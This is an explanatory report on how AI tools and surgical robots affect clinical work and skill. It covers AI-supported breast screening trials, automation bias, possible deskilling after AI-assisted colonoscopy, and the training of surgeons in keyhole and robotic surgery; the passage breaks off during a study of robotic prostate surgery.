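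A stricter test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Many are cancers that the radiologists missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval was below 1.20, the limit they had set in advance for counting the software as no worse than double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference, 82 interval cancers against 93, could easily be chance. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that removing most of the second readings did much harm.

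Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed in the software group and 73.8% of those in the other group. Any harmless cancers that the software helped to find would raise its percentage without helping patients, so the true advantage may be smaller. The researchers did not report deaths.

### Germany's larger study

The German study PRAIM covered more than four times as many women as MASAI, but without random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. The software came from Vara, whose staff were among the researchers.

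Two radiologists still read every examination in PRAIM. The software tagged more than half of them as normal. If a radiologist dismissed an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same proportion of women either way.

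The study's weakness is that radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the software, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the easy cases in Vara's viewer and switched to their old viewer for the harder ones, partly because Vara's at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, the group read without AI contained more cancer. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit while collecting data and had to replace their planned analysis with one that compared similar cases read by the same pairs of radiologists.

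Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported advantage comes from the statistical model. Several alternative methods gave similar results, and MASAI's randomized result is in the same direction. PRAIM shows that the software can work with many radiologists and five makes of machine, whereas MASAI used one make. However, PRAIM is weaker evidence for the size of the gain.

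In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software tagged as normal. Reading such an examination took 39 seconds on average, so if both readers spent that long, they worked roughly 170 hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the number of readings would have fallen by 57%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

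### Hours saved in a programme of 100,000 women

At the rates in the MASAI trial, screening 100,000 women would take radiologists about 207,500 readings with double reading and about 115,500 with the software, a difference of 92,000. Double reading comes to slightly more than two readings per woman, apparently because the researchers counted both radiologists at each consensus meeting, where they settle difficult cases.

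MASAI's researchers did not time the readings, but they have used 50 an hour as a typical speed. At that speed, the programme saves 1,840 of 4,150 hours, or about one year's work for a full-time radiologist. This probably overstates the saving, since the software mostly removes second readings of easy cases. If each of those took 39 seconds, as in Germany, the saving would be about 1,000 hours.

Cheaper readings bring in few extra women, because programmes invite women by age and charge them little or nothing. The elasticity of demand in the earlier formula is therefore close to zero, and readers lose almost all the work that is saved unless programmes invite more women. To keep readers as busy as before, a programme would have to screen 80% more women. The German programme invited women aged 50 to 69 at the time of PRAIM. If each year of age brought in equal numbers, extending it to ages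 45 to 74 would add about 50%, and extending it to Sweden's range of 40 to 74 would add about 75%, nearly making up the loss. Sweden has little room left to expand in this way because it already invites that wider range.

The tool saves reading hours only where it replaces a second reader. Korea's national programme already uses a single reader, so AI support did not reduce the number of readings there. Radiologists did find more cancers with it, 5.70 per 1,000 women against 5.01 without it, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

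### Where the hours go

Capio Sankt Göran hospital in Stockholm used the time saved to clear a backlog. Its radiologists were working evenings and weekends to keep up with screening until June 2023, when the hospital replaced one of the two readers with software. In Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* (2026), Karin Dembrower, who heads the department, reports that the queues and out-of-hours work have ended and that radiologists spend more time on women with a diagnosis. She mentions no job losses. Radiologists paid per reading would have lost income from the same change.

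Advisers to Region Skåne, the part of Sweden where MASAI took place, concluded in the region's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024) that hospitals may use AI with one radiologist, but gave the change a priority of only 6 on a scale where 1 is most urgent. They expected it to free radiologists for other work, and saving money was not the motive. The assessment behind the decision, HTA syd's report of the same title (2024), compared costs under four scenarios and two software prices and found no saving in any of them.

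Radiologists read so quickly, at 50 readings an hour, that the software saves about 66 seconds of their time per woman. It pays for itself only if it costs less per woman than the radiologist's pay for that time. A hospital therefore has little financial reason to buy it to cut staff, but it has a good reason if it can't find radiologists to hire. This would change if the software's price fell or the shortage of radiologists ended.

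Some hospitals may also stop using human readers and rely on AI alone. Before changing its routine, Dembrower's hospital ran a trial that assessed 55,581 women's mammograms in three ways. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, and AI alone found 246 with about half as many recalls. Dembrower's team is now looking at AI alone. If that becomes normal, radiologists will keep the follow-up tests and biopsies but lose nearly all the screen reading.

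### One reader and a wrong suggestion

With double reading, a second radiologist may notice the first one's mistake. A radiologist who reads alone has only the software as a check, and may trust it too much.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists in three groups by experience. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

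When the suggestion was right, all three groups chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the danger.

The experiment exaggerates the everyday risk, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer. The main comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so we also can't tell how well the same radiologists would have graded the difficult cases by themselves.

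*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with ten readers from England's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, first unaided and then with commercial software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The typical reader caught 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second in these images when they used the software. False alarms did less damage, and readers were better at dismissing harmless findings with the software than without it.

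Failing to flag a cancer is therefore a more dangerous error for the software than a false alarm. Under MASAI's rules, a low score removes the second reader and indicates to the remaining one that cancer is unlikely, so both safeguards weaken if the software underrates a cancer. Two unaided readers who each caught 71% of such cancers would together catch about 92% if their mistakes were unrelated. Real pairs would catch fewer, since a cancer that is hard for one radiologist to see is usually hard for another, but 92% is far above 39%.

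MASAI's results include any harm of this kind, and screening with the software still caught a larger share of cancers overall, so the software evidently prevented more misses than it caused. But all but two of the trial's 16 readers had more than five years' experience of screening, and the researchers let only those with more than two years read alone. The trial didn't test what would happen if a newly qualified radiologist worked alone with the software. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, commenting on the English study, called for particular care in preparing trainees and young radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

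A programme that moves to single reading may therefore need more experienced readers. But it gives beginners less practice on ordinary cases and removes the check of a more experienced colleague reading the same images.

### What screening programmes had decided by late 2026

Sweden and Denmark have gone furthest among the countries described here. Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. In Denmark's programme, AI cut the reading workload by about a third while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In Germany, PRAIM's sites used software from 2021, with two radiologists still reading. Vara's new certificate allows programmes to let the software close some normal cases.

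Ireland's health service was still "exploring" AI in October 2026, citing rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers mainly take the images, so software that reads mammograms would do little to relieve that shortage.

England chose to run its own trial first, to test whether software can replace the second reader. The trial, EDITH, began on 23 November 2026 at 30 sites with a budget of £10 million, and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

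## Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

Breast-screening software reduces the amount of reading radiologists do. In a colonoscopy, a doctor using software still has to steer the camera through the large bowel and remove any growths found. But doctors who get used to the software may become worse at finding growths without it.

### The task and the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining for about ten minutes while drawing the tube back. The doctor mainly looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They can usually be removed during the examination, so finding them prevents cancer. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, most often small or flat ones.

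A hospital can't easily tell what a doctor missed, so it tracks the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of a doctor's colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer afterwards. The measure is crude, though, because a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, and a doctor who sees older patients will have a higher rate.

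Detection software uses a neural network trained on large collections of labelled colonoscopy images and video. It analyses the live picture and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, the general name for a growth on the bowel lining. Some systems also make a sound. The doctor decides whether the box contains a real polyp and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it misses an adenoma behind a fold that the doctor didn't open.

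### What the software adds while it is on

In pooled results from 28 randomized trials with 23,861 patients, the software raised the adenoma detection rate by about 20% and cut missed adenomas by 55%, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. The 20% rise is relative, so a rate of 30% would become 36%. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, analysed each product separately for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments. Detection rose with every product, though for two of them the gain could have been due to chance.

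The evidence from ordinary hospitals is mixed. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, researchers gave the software to 42 randomly chosen hospitals and clinics for American veterans and compared them with 97 others (Calafiore, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, 2026). Detection rose by 4 percentage points at the sites that adopted the software and fell slightly at the others (American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). But a randomized trial among very experienced doctors in German private practices found no benefit (*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, 2026). A trial at expert centres also found no significant benefit for patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer (AGA, *AI assistance does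 not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*).

No randomized trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths. In 2026, HMP Global Learning Network reported an American comparison in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the two groups had colonoscopies in different years and other things may have improved in between.

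Downes and colleagues estimate that the software lengthens a colonoscopy by up to about a minute and a half. It also leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps, and patients with more detected growths may need more follow-up examinations. In the earlier formula, t is slightly above 1, so the software gives hospitals no reason to want fewer endoscopists.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed without the software once they had become used to it. They used records from four Polish centres that had joined a randomized trial. The centres installed the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, the equipment switched the software on or off at random according to the examination date, so the same doctors worked with it on some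 days and without it on others.

The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with those from the three months after. The period ran from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. That left 1,443 unaided colonoscopies by 19 doctors, who averaged 27.6 years of experience.

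In colonoscopies done without the AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before it was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Some press reports have wrongly given 28.4% as the rate with AI, which was 25.3% in a further 734 patients.

The drop is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjusting for differences between patients, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). That would lower a patient's chance from 28.4% to about 21.5%. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. The doctors therefore seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a change in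 how often doctors found them.

### Other explanations for the drop

Patients were not randomly assigned to the period before or after, and those in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues point out that men have more adenomas, so the extra men should have raised the rate. But age matters more in their own data, where doctors found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60 and 36% of older ones. The adjusted estimate allows for age only by splitting patients at 60. More than a third of the records also gave no reason for the examination, so it is hard to tell whether the two groups had similar problems.

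The centres also did more of these colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795 in the first, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. Budzyń and colleagues report that Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have replaced screening examinations with other ones and worked no harder overall. But the kind of patient they saw also changed partway through the study, which Budzyń and colleagues list as a possible source of error.

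With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had managed alone a few months before. If the software had raised detection by a fifth, as in the pooled trials, the rate would have been about 34%. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that randomized trials may exaggerate the software's benefit, because doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it. But something unrelated to AI, such as the change in patients, may have lowered the rate on all days, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

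A few doctors account for much of the drop. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they started highest. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the fall at those centres.

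Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They suppose that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the screen when they used detection software, much as readers' eyes settled on fewer points in the English mammography study. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software to draw a box might keep waiting when it is off. That habit could form in weeks, and a doctor could probably drop it faster than relearn a lost skill.

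In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may reallocate their skill. When software watches for polyps, doctors may get less practice at spotting them and concentrate on exposing the whole lining and judging which growths matter. They wrote that this is harmless as long as hospitals ensure that doctors can still cope when the software is missing or wrong. The Polish study can't be used to test this idea, because it has no data on how thoroughly the doctors inspected the bowel or how long they took.

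The Polish researchers became more cautious. When the study came out in August 2025, they told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their December reply to the letters, they called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for better studies to establish whether the effect was real.

### Studies in Japan and Norway

Two other studies found no loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed the software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas from the start kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

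For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 endoscopists in Norway work without the software, then with it, then without it again. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The researchers measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This rate is easier to record than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory test, but doctors estimate polyp size by eye.

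| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the software and no worse after it was removed. The less experienced ones found polyps in clearly more patients while using it. After it was removed, their rate still looked higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. Three of the seven less experienced doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's rate. The study included so few examinations by these doctors that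 it could also have missed a modest lasting effect in either direction.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software, which would fit a habit of waiting for the software to flag polyps. But this explanation doesn't account for the Japanese result, because the doctors there also switched between rooms with and without the software. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the Japanese doctors may have improved over three years for unrelated reasons, which could have hidden a loss.

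The case for deskilling in colonoscopy rests on one study, whose result has several rival explanations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. Yuichi Mori, an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian study, and his Polish colleagues have called for randomized trials to settle the question.

### The doctor's skill and the pair's results

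Results with a tool are a poor guide to the skill of the person using it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate rose by almost 8 points with the software, but they were no better without it afterwards. A tool could also improve a doctor's results while the doctor's unaided skill falls, and a hospital that recorded only the results with the tool would not notice.

Whether that would harm patients depends on how often the software is off. Suppose that unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, and that detection with the software rises to 34%, as the trials would suggest. A hospital that always uses the software finds more adenomas than before, although its doctors have become worse at finding them unaided. If the software is on for less than about half of its colonoscopies, the hospital finds fewer adenomas than before and its patients are worse off. But if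 the rate with the software is only 25.3%, as it was in Poland, patients are worse off however often it is on.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks some lost skills don't matter. He told AAMCNews, in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, that he can no longer read a map and that this is fine. But he worries that AI tools are not always available. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire said doctors would need the old skill in situations such as cyber-attacks and computer failures.

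### Should doctors have to practise without AI?

Airlines have faced the same problem with the autopilot. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cited a study of airline pilots as evidence that heavy automation weakens manual flying. Wachter thinks medicine could learn from the simulator tests that pilots must pass every six months, for example by designing AI tools that sometimes test or coach the doctor.

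The comparison with pilots supports testing doctors' unaided skill, but it is harder to apply to how they practise that skill. Pilots can practise in a simulator without hurting anyone, but a doctor who practises on real patients with the software off may miss adenomas that it would have found. The better the software is, the greater this risk to patients. A loss of skill is also harder to notice in medicine. Bad flying is obvious at once, whereas a missed adenoma may take years to become a cancer, and nobody may connect the cancer with the examination.

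Several doctors have nevertheless proposed regular unaided practice. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and to record doctors' results with and without it separately. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, who wrote another letter in the same exchange, want trainees to have regular sessions without AI. They worry that beginners will learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of American trainees, recommends that trainees meet clear standards for finding polyps unaided before they use the software.

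No medical body appears to have made unaided practice compulsory. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy came closest in December 2025 with its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues). The curriculum calls for doctors to be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, and for hospitals to monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce it. If the results are bad, a hospital may consider withdrawing the software. The curriculum also suggests that measuring AI's effect on doctors' abilities might require a period without it, but does not ask doctors to practise without AI regularly.

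The society's members voted on these recommendations in February 2025, six months before the Polish study appeared. The curriculum makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI because evidence is lacking. It describes the society's position statements as "not rules".

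## Keyhole and robotic surgery and the training of surgeons

Endoscopists do much the same job with detection software as without it, but surgeons had to learn a new way of operating when cameras arrived around 1990, and another when robots spread after 2000. The robots also changed who gets to practise.

### Removing a gallbladder through small cuts

Surgeons remove the gallbladder, a pouch under the liver that stores bile, when it fills with painful stones. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The surgeon must cut the cystic duct without cutting the common bile duct. In open surgery, the surgeon works through a long cut in the abdomen, looking down at the organs and feeling them by hand.

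In keyhole surgery, which doctors call laparoscopic, the surgeon makes a few small cuts, passes a camera through one and long thin instruments through the others, and operates while watching a screen. Patients recover faster, but the surgeon sees a flat picture, has little sense of touch and, when removing a gallbladder, sees the cystic duct from below instead of from above. The instruments pivot where they enter the body, so moving a hand to the left moves the tip to the right.

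The technique spread quickly and with little control. In 1989 the organizers of an American surgical meeting turned down Jacques Perissat's talk on it, so he showed a videotape in a remote corner of the exhibition area. The tape drew a bigger audience than the lectures in the main hall, according to *Educational Scoring System in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. (Cholecystectomy is the removal of the gallbladder.) Most surgeons who took up the operation learned it in courses of one to three days, then performed it unsupervised.

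Surgeons had injured the bile duct in fewer than 0.2% of open gallbladder removals. In the early 1990s, hospitals reported injuries in 0.5% to 1.5% of keyhole ones, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a history of the technique. In the largest count, *Bile duct injury after laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, MacFadyen and colleagues reviewed 114,005 American operations from 1989 to 1995 and found 561 major injuries, about 0.5%. The injuries typically happened when the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct.

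In *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1995), the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of American surgeons, measured how the risk of bile duct injury changed with practice. Fifteen patients were injured in 8,839 keyhole operations by 55 surgeons, and 90% of the injuries happened within a surgeon's first 30 operations. The club's statistical model put the risk at 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth. Of the factors examined, only the surgeon's experience made a significant difference.

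Fifteen injuries are too few to determine the exact shape of the curve, and techniques were improving for everyone in those years, which may explain some of the fall in risk. But nearly all the injuries happened during the 55 surgeons' first 30 operations, which made up at most 1,650 operations, less than a fifth of the total. By the fiftieth operation, the estimated risk had fallen to the level of open surgery. Until then, surgeons who probably did the open operation well were several times more likely to injure a patient with the new one, so their old skill had not carried over.

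Surgeons also had to keep their skill in open surgery. In an earlier study by the same club, *A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (1991), they had to switch from keyhole to open surgery in 72 cases (4.7%), most often because inflammation hid the anatomy.

### Moving the learning curve into residency

The club suggested that hospitals might require surgeons to get past the dangerous early part of the learning curve before letting them do the operation independently. American surgeons eventually went further and moved that part into residency, where a senior surgeon is in the room.

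Simulators took over some of the earliest practice. The simplest is a box with a camera inside and holes for the instruments, in which trainees move small objects, cut gauze and tie knots while watching a screen. American surgeons built a standard test, Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, from a written exam and five timed tasks in such a box. The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, made the test compulsory for residents finishing from about 2010. By then surgeons had been doing keyhole gallbladder operations for two decades, and the surge of injuries was long past. The tasks test only how well someone handles the instruments, so trainees still need practice on patients to learn to recognize the right duct in an inflamed abdomen.

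Surgeons had more patients to practise on. A Johns Hopkins University team led by Claudia Steiner found that the rate of gallbladder removal in Maryland rose by 28% between the late 1980s and 1992. An easier recovery evidently persuaded people to have an operation they would otherwise have put off. Because this growth came from a better operation rather than a lower price, the simple elasticity formula misses it. The risk of dying from the operation fell by about a third, but total deaths barely changed because so many more people had it.

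Residents got a large share of the work. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) Surgery Resident Operative Logs* (Drake, Aarabi and colleagues, 2017) used the official records of 24,432 American residents who finished general surgery training between 1990 and 2013. By the end of that period, the average resident did about 110 keyhole gallbladder removals in five years, more than twice the 50 it took for the club's estimated risk to fall to the old level. Researchers now assume that surgeons get through the keyhole learning curve before they finish training. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* uses the keyhole injury rate as the benchmark for surgeons who are new to the robot.

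The official requirements have grown as well. When Drake and colleagues wrote, a resident needed a minimum of 750 major operations to graduate, including 60 basic and 25 complex keyhole operations. By 2025 the minimums were 850, 100 and 75, according to Trinity Health Michigan's *2025 Defined Category Averages* (2025), a table of one programme's results. The programme's graduating residents averaged 234 basic and 122 complex keyhole operations. The minimum for complex keyhole operations tripled and the total rose by 13%, while the residency stayed at five years.

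### The open operation becomes rare

Residents could learn new techniques without losing practice in old ones if they did more operations, but Drake and colleagues found little increase in the total. Residents who trained before the United States limited their working week to 80 hours averaged 949 major operations, and those who trained entirely under the limit averaged 946. The average later rose slightly, partly because a rule change let two residents claim credit for different parts of one operation. But the mix changed. Residents did fewer operations on blood vessels, injured patients, children and breasts, and more in the abdomen, where the average number of keyhole appendix removals rose from under ten to over fifty. Drake and colleagues say the central difficulty is having to learn two techniques for the same operation and do both well.

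Keyhole operations have displaced open ones in surgical training. At the hospital in *Feasibility and Safety of Laparoscopic Appendectomy Performed by Residents*, surgical residents often remove an appendix by keyhole surgery as their first abdominal operation, without having learned the open version that used to come first. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* shows that the number of hysterectomies (removals of the womb) per American gynaecology resident held steady from 2018 to 2024, but keyhole operations replaced abdominal and vaginal ones. Irish gynaecology trainees in 2021 were less confident about doing abdominal and vaginal hysterectomies than trainees in 2014, according to a survey cited in *Evaluation of robotic exposure among gynecological surgeons*.

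The open operations that remain are poorly suited to training. Surgeons now reserve open surgery for the most complicated patients, so senior surgeons do more of it themselves, according to *Assessment of Surgeon Performance of Advanced Open Surgical Skills*. Trainees no longer have the easy open cases they used to start with before working up to hard ones.

Other things have changed too. American residents spend about 30% of their 80-hour week on electronic records and paperwork, according to a study that the American College of Surgeons cites, and second-year residents who spent more time on these tasks tended to log slightly fewer operations. Open surgery has not vanished everywhere. In the three-year residency that *Impact of a Simulated Laparoscopic Training Program* describes, residents who finished between 2012 and 2015 averaged 25 open gallbladder removals and 117 keyhole ones, and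 did far more open appendix removals than keyhole ones.

### A surgeon who can operate alone

Surgeons control the da Vinci robot, which the American company Intuitive has sold since 2000, from a console about 15 feet from the patient. They steer arms that hold the camera and instruments inside the body. The robot gives them a magnified, three-dimensional view and filters out tremor, and its instruments move in the same direction as their hands, unlike those in ordinary keyhole surgery. In the United States, fewer than 1% of surgeons removed prostates with a robot in 2003. In 2010, 86% of men who had surgery for prostate cancer had a robot-assisted operation.

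Robotic surgery also removed the need for a trainee's hands in the patient. Open surgery usually takes four hands, so a senior surgeon needs a resident to hold tissue back, suck away blood and tie off vessels. The resident learns by helping and takes over more of the operation over the years. In robotic surgery, one surgeon at the console can control all four robotic arms.

Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years watching how robotic surgery affected residents' training. He observed 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, at five hospitals, then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 more leading US teaching hospitals. He published the results in *Shadow Learning* (2018) and described them again in *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators* (2022).

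In robotic operations, residents either stood at the bedside clearing smoke and fluid or watched from a second console. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), Beane describes a senior resident who does much of an open prostate operation herself, with her supervisor's hands next to hers. Six months later, she will be lucky to get more than 15 minutes at the controls during a four-hour robotic one. Beane told UC Santa Barbara, for *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery. He gave no calculation, but 15 minutes is about one-sixteenth of a four-hour operation, which is consistent with his estimate if the resident leads most of an open one.

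The supervisor has good reason to keep the controls, because a resident is slower and more time under anaesthetic adds to the patient's risk. In open surgery, a supervisor can take over a difficult step while the resident goes on helping. On the robot, control passes entirely from one person to the other. A resident told Beane that losing the controls was like being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap".

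Hospitals gave up little to teach residents open surgery, because they needed the residents' labour anyway. With the robot, every minute of practice takes up the hospital's time and adds some risk for the patient.

### How a minority learned anyway

Only a minority of the residents became competent on the robot. Beane calls their approach *shadow learning*, because they broke the norms of surgical education out of their teachers' sight.

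Some residents concentrated on robotics from medical school onwards and neglected the rest of their training. Others rehearsed on their own, including one who watched a recording of a one-hour operation about 200 times. Simulators also helped, but the software often ran only on the real console, so residents had to wait until an operating room was empty, usually in the evening. When Beane last checked, around 2021, most hospitals required only about four hours of simulator practice a year.

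The third way was to operate near the limit of one's ability with hardly any supervision. Some residents worked for star surgeons who were officially running several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part. Others rotated from famous hospitals to places with less robotic experience, where the supervising surgeons trusted them and were less able to notice mistakes.

These residents did learn, but surgeons gave more console time to residents who already looked good, which left less practice for the others. The successful residents also became narrow specialists, though most were heading for jobs that needed general surgeons. If a surgeon using a robot nicks a large vein, the team has to detach the machine quickly and open the patient up, and a resident who skipped open surgery to learn robotics is badly prepared for that. Residents who hadn't mastered the robot were still allowed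 to use it on patients once they finished training.

Beane's evidence comes from leading teaching hospitals and relies on surgeons' opinions of their trainees rather than measurements of skill. The hospitals may also have improved since his visits. But later surveys are consistent with his findings. In *Current training landscape for novice robotic surgeons*, an international survey by young urologists, novices most often reported that they could train on only 20% to 30% of their hospital's robotic cancer operations. In the United States, residents now often start on the console with gallbladder removal. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, found that trainees in structured programmes can take part safely, without more complications. It also raises the concern that time spent on the robot may leave residents worse at keyhole surgery. In 73 Michigan hospitals, the share of operations done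 with robots rose from 1.8% in 2012 to about 15% in 2018, and keyhole surgery, which had been growing, began to decline.

Beane cites a review of 50 randomized trials in which robotic operations had results similar to open and keyhole ones and took slightly longer. Given how many surgeons start work without enough practice, he thinks it "something of a miracle" that the results aren't worse, and suggests that experienced surgeons may be making up for inexperienced ones. The robot may also make up for some of the missing skill.

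### Weaker surgeons gained the most

Ashtari Tafti (2024) tested that possibility in *Technology, Skills, and Performance* among men who had their prostates removed for cancer in English public hospitals between 2004 and 2018. Surgeons used the robot for 5% of these operations in 2007 and 80% in 2017.

She first needed a measure of each surgeon's skill that the robot could not have affected, so she used operations from 2004 to 2007, before robots were common. For each surgeon, she compared two numbers:

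skill ratio = (complications predicted for this surgeon's patients) ÷ (complications expected if an average surgeon had treated the same patients)

Both numbers are calculated using the patients' age, illnesses and other characteristics, so surgeons are not penalized for treating sicker men. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more complications than an average surgeon would have had. Complications here include deaths and emergency readmissions within 30 days, blood transfusions, and urinary or erectile problems that needed further surgery.

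Complications followed 8% of robotic operations and 19% of the others, a gap that arose partly because healthier men tended to get the robot. To separate the robot's effect from this difference in health, Ashtari Tafti calculated how much farther each man lived from the nearest hospital with a robot than from the nearest hospital of any kind. A man whose nearest hospital had a robot had about a 60% chance of a robotic operation, and every extra 10 kilometres cut that chance by about 6 percentage points. The extra distance should affect his recovery only through the kind of operation he gets, so she could estimate the robot's effect by comparing the recoveries of near and distant patients.

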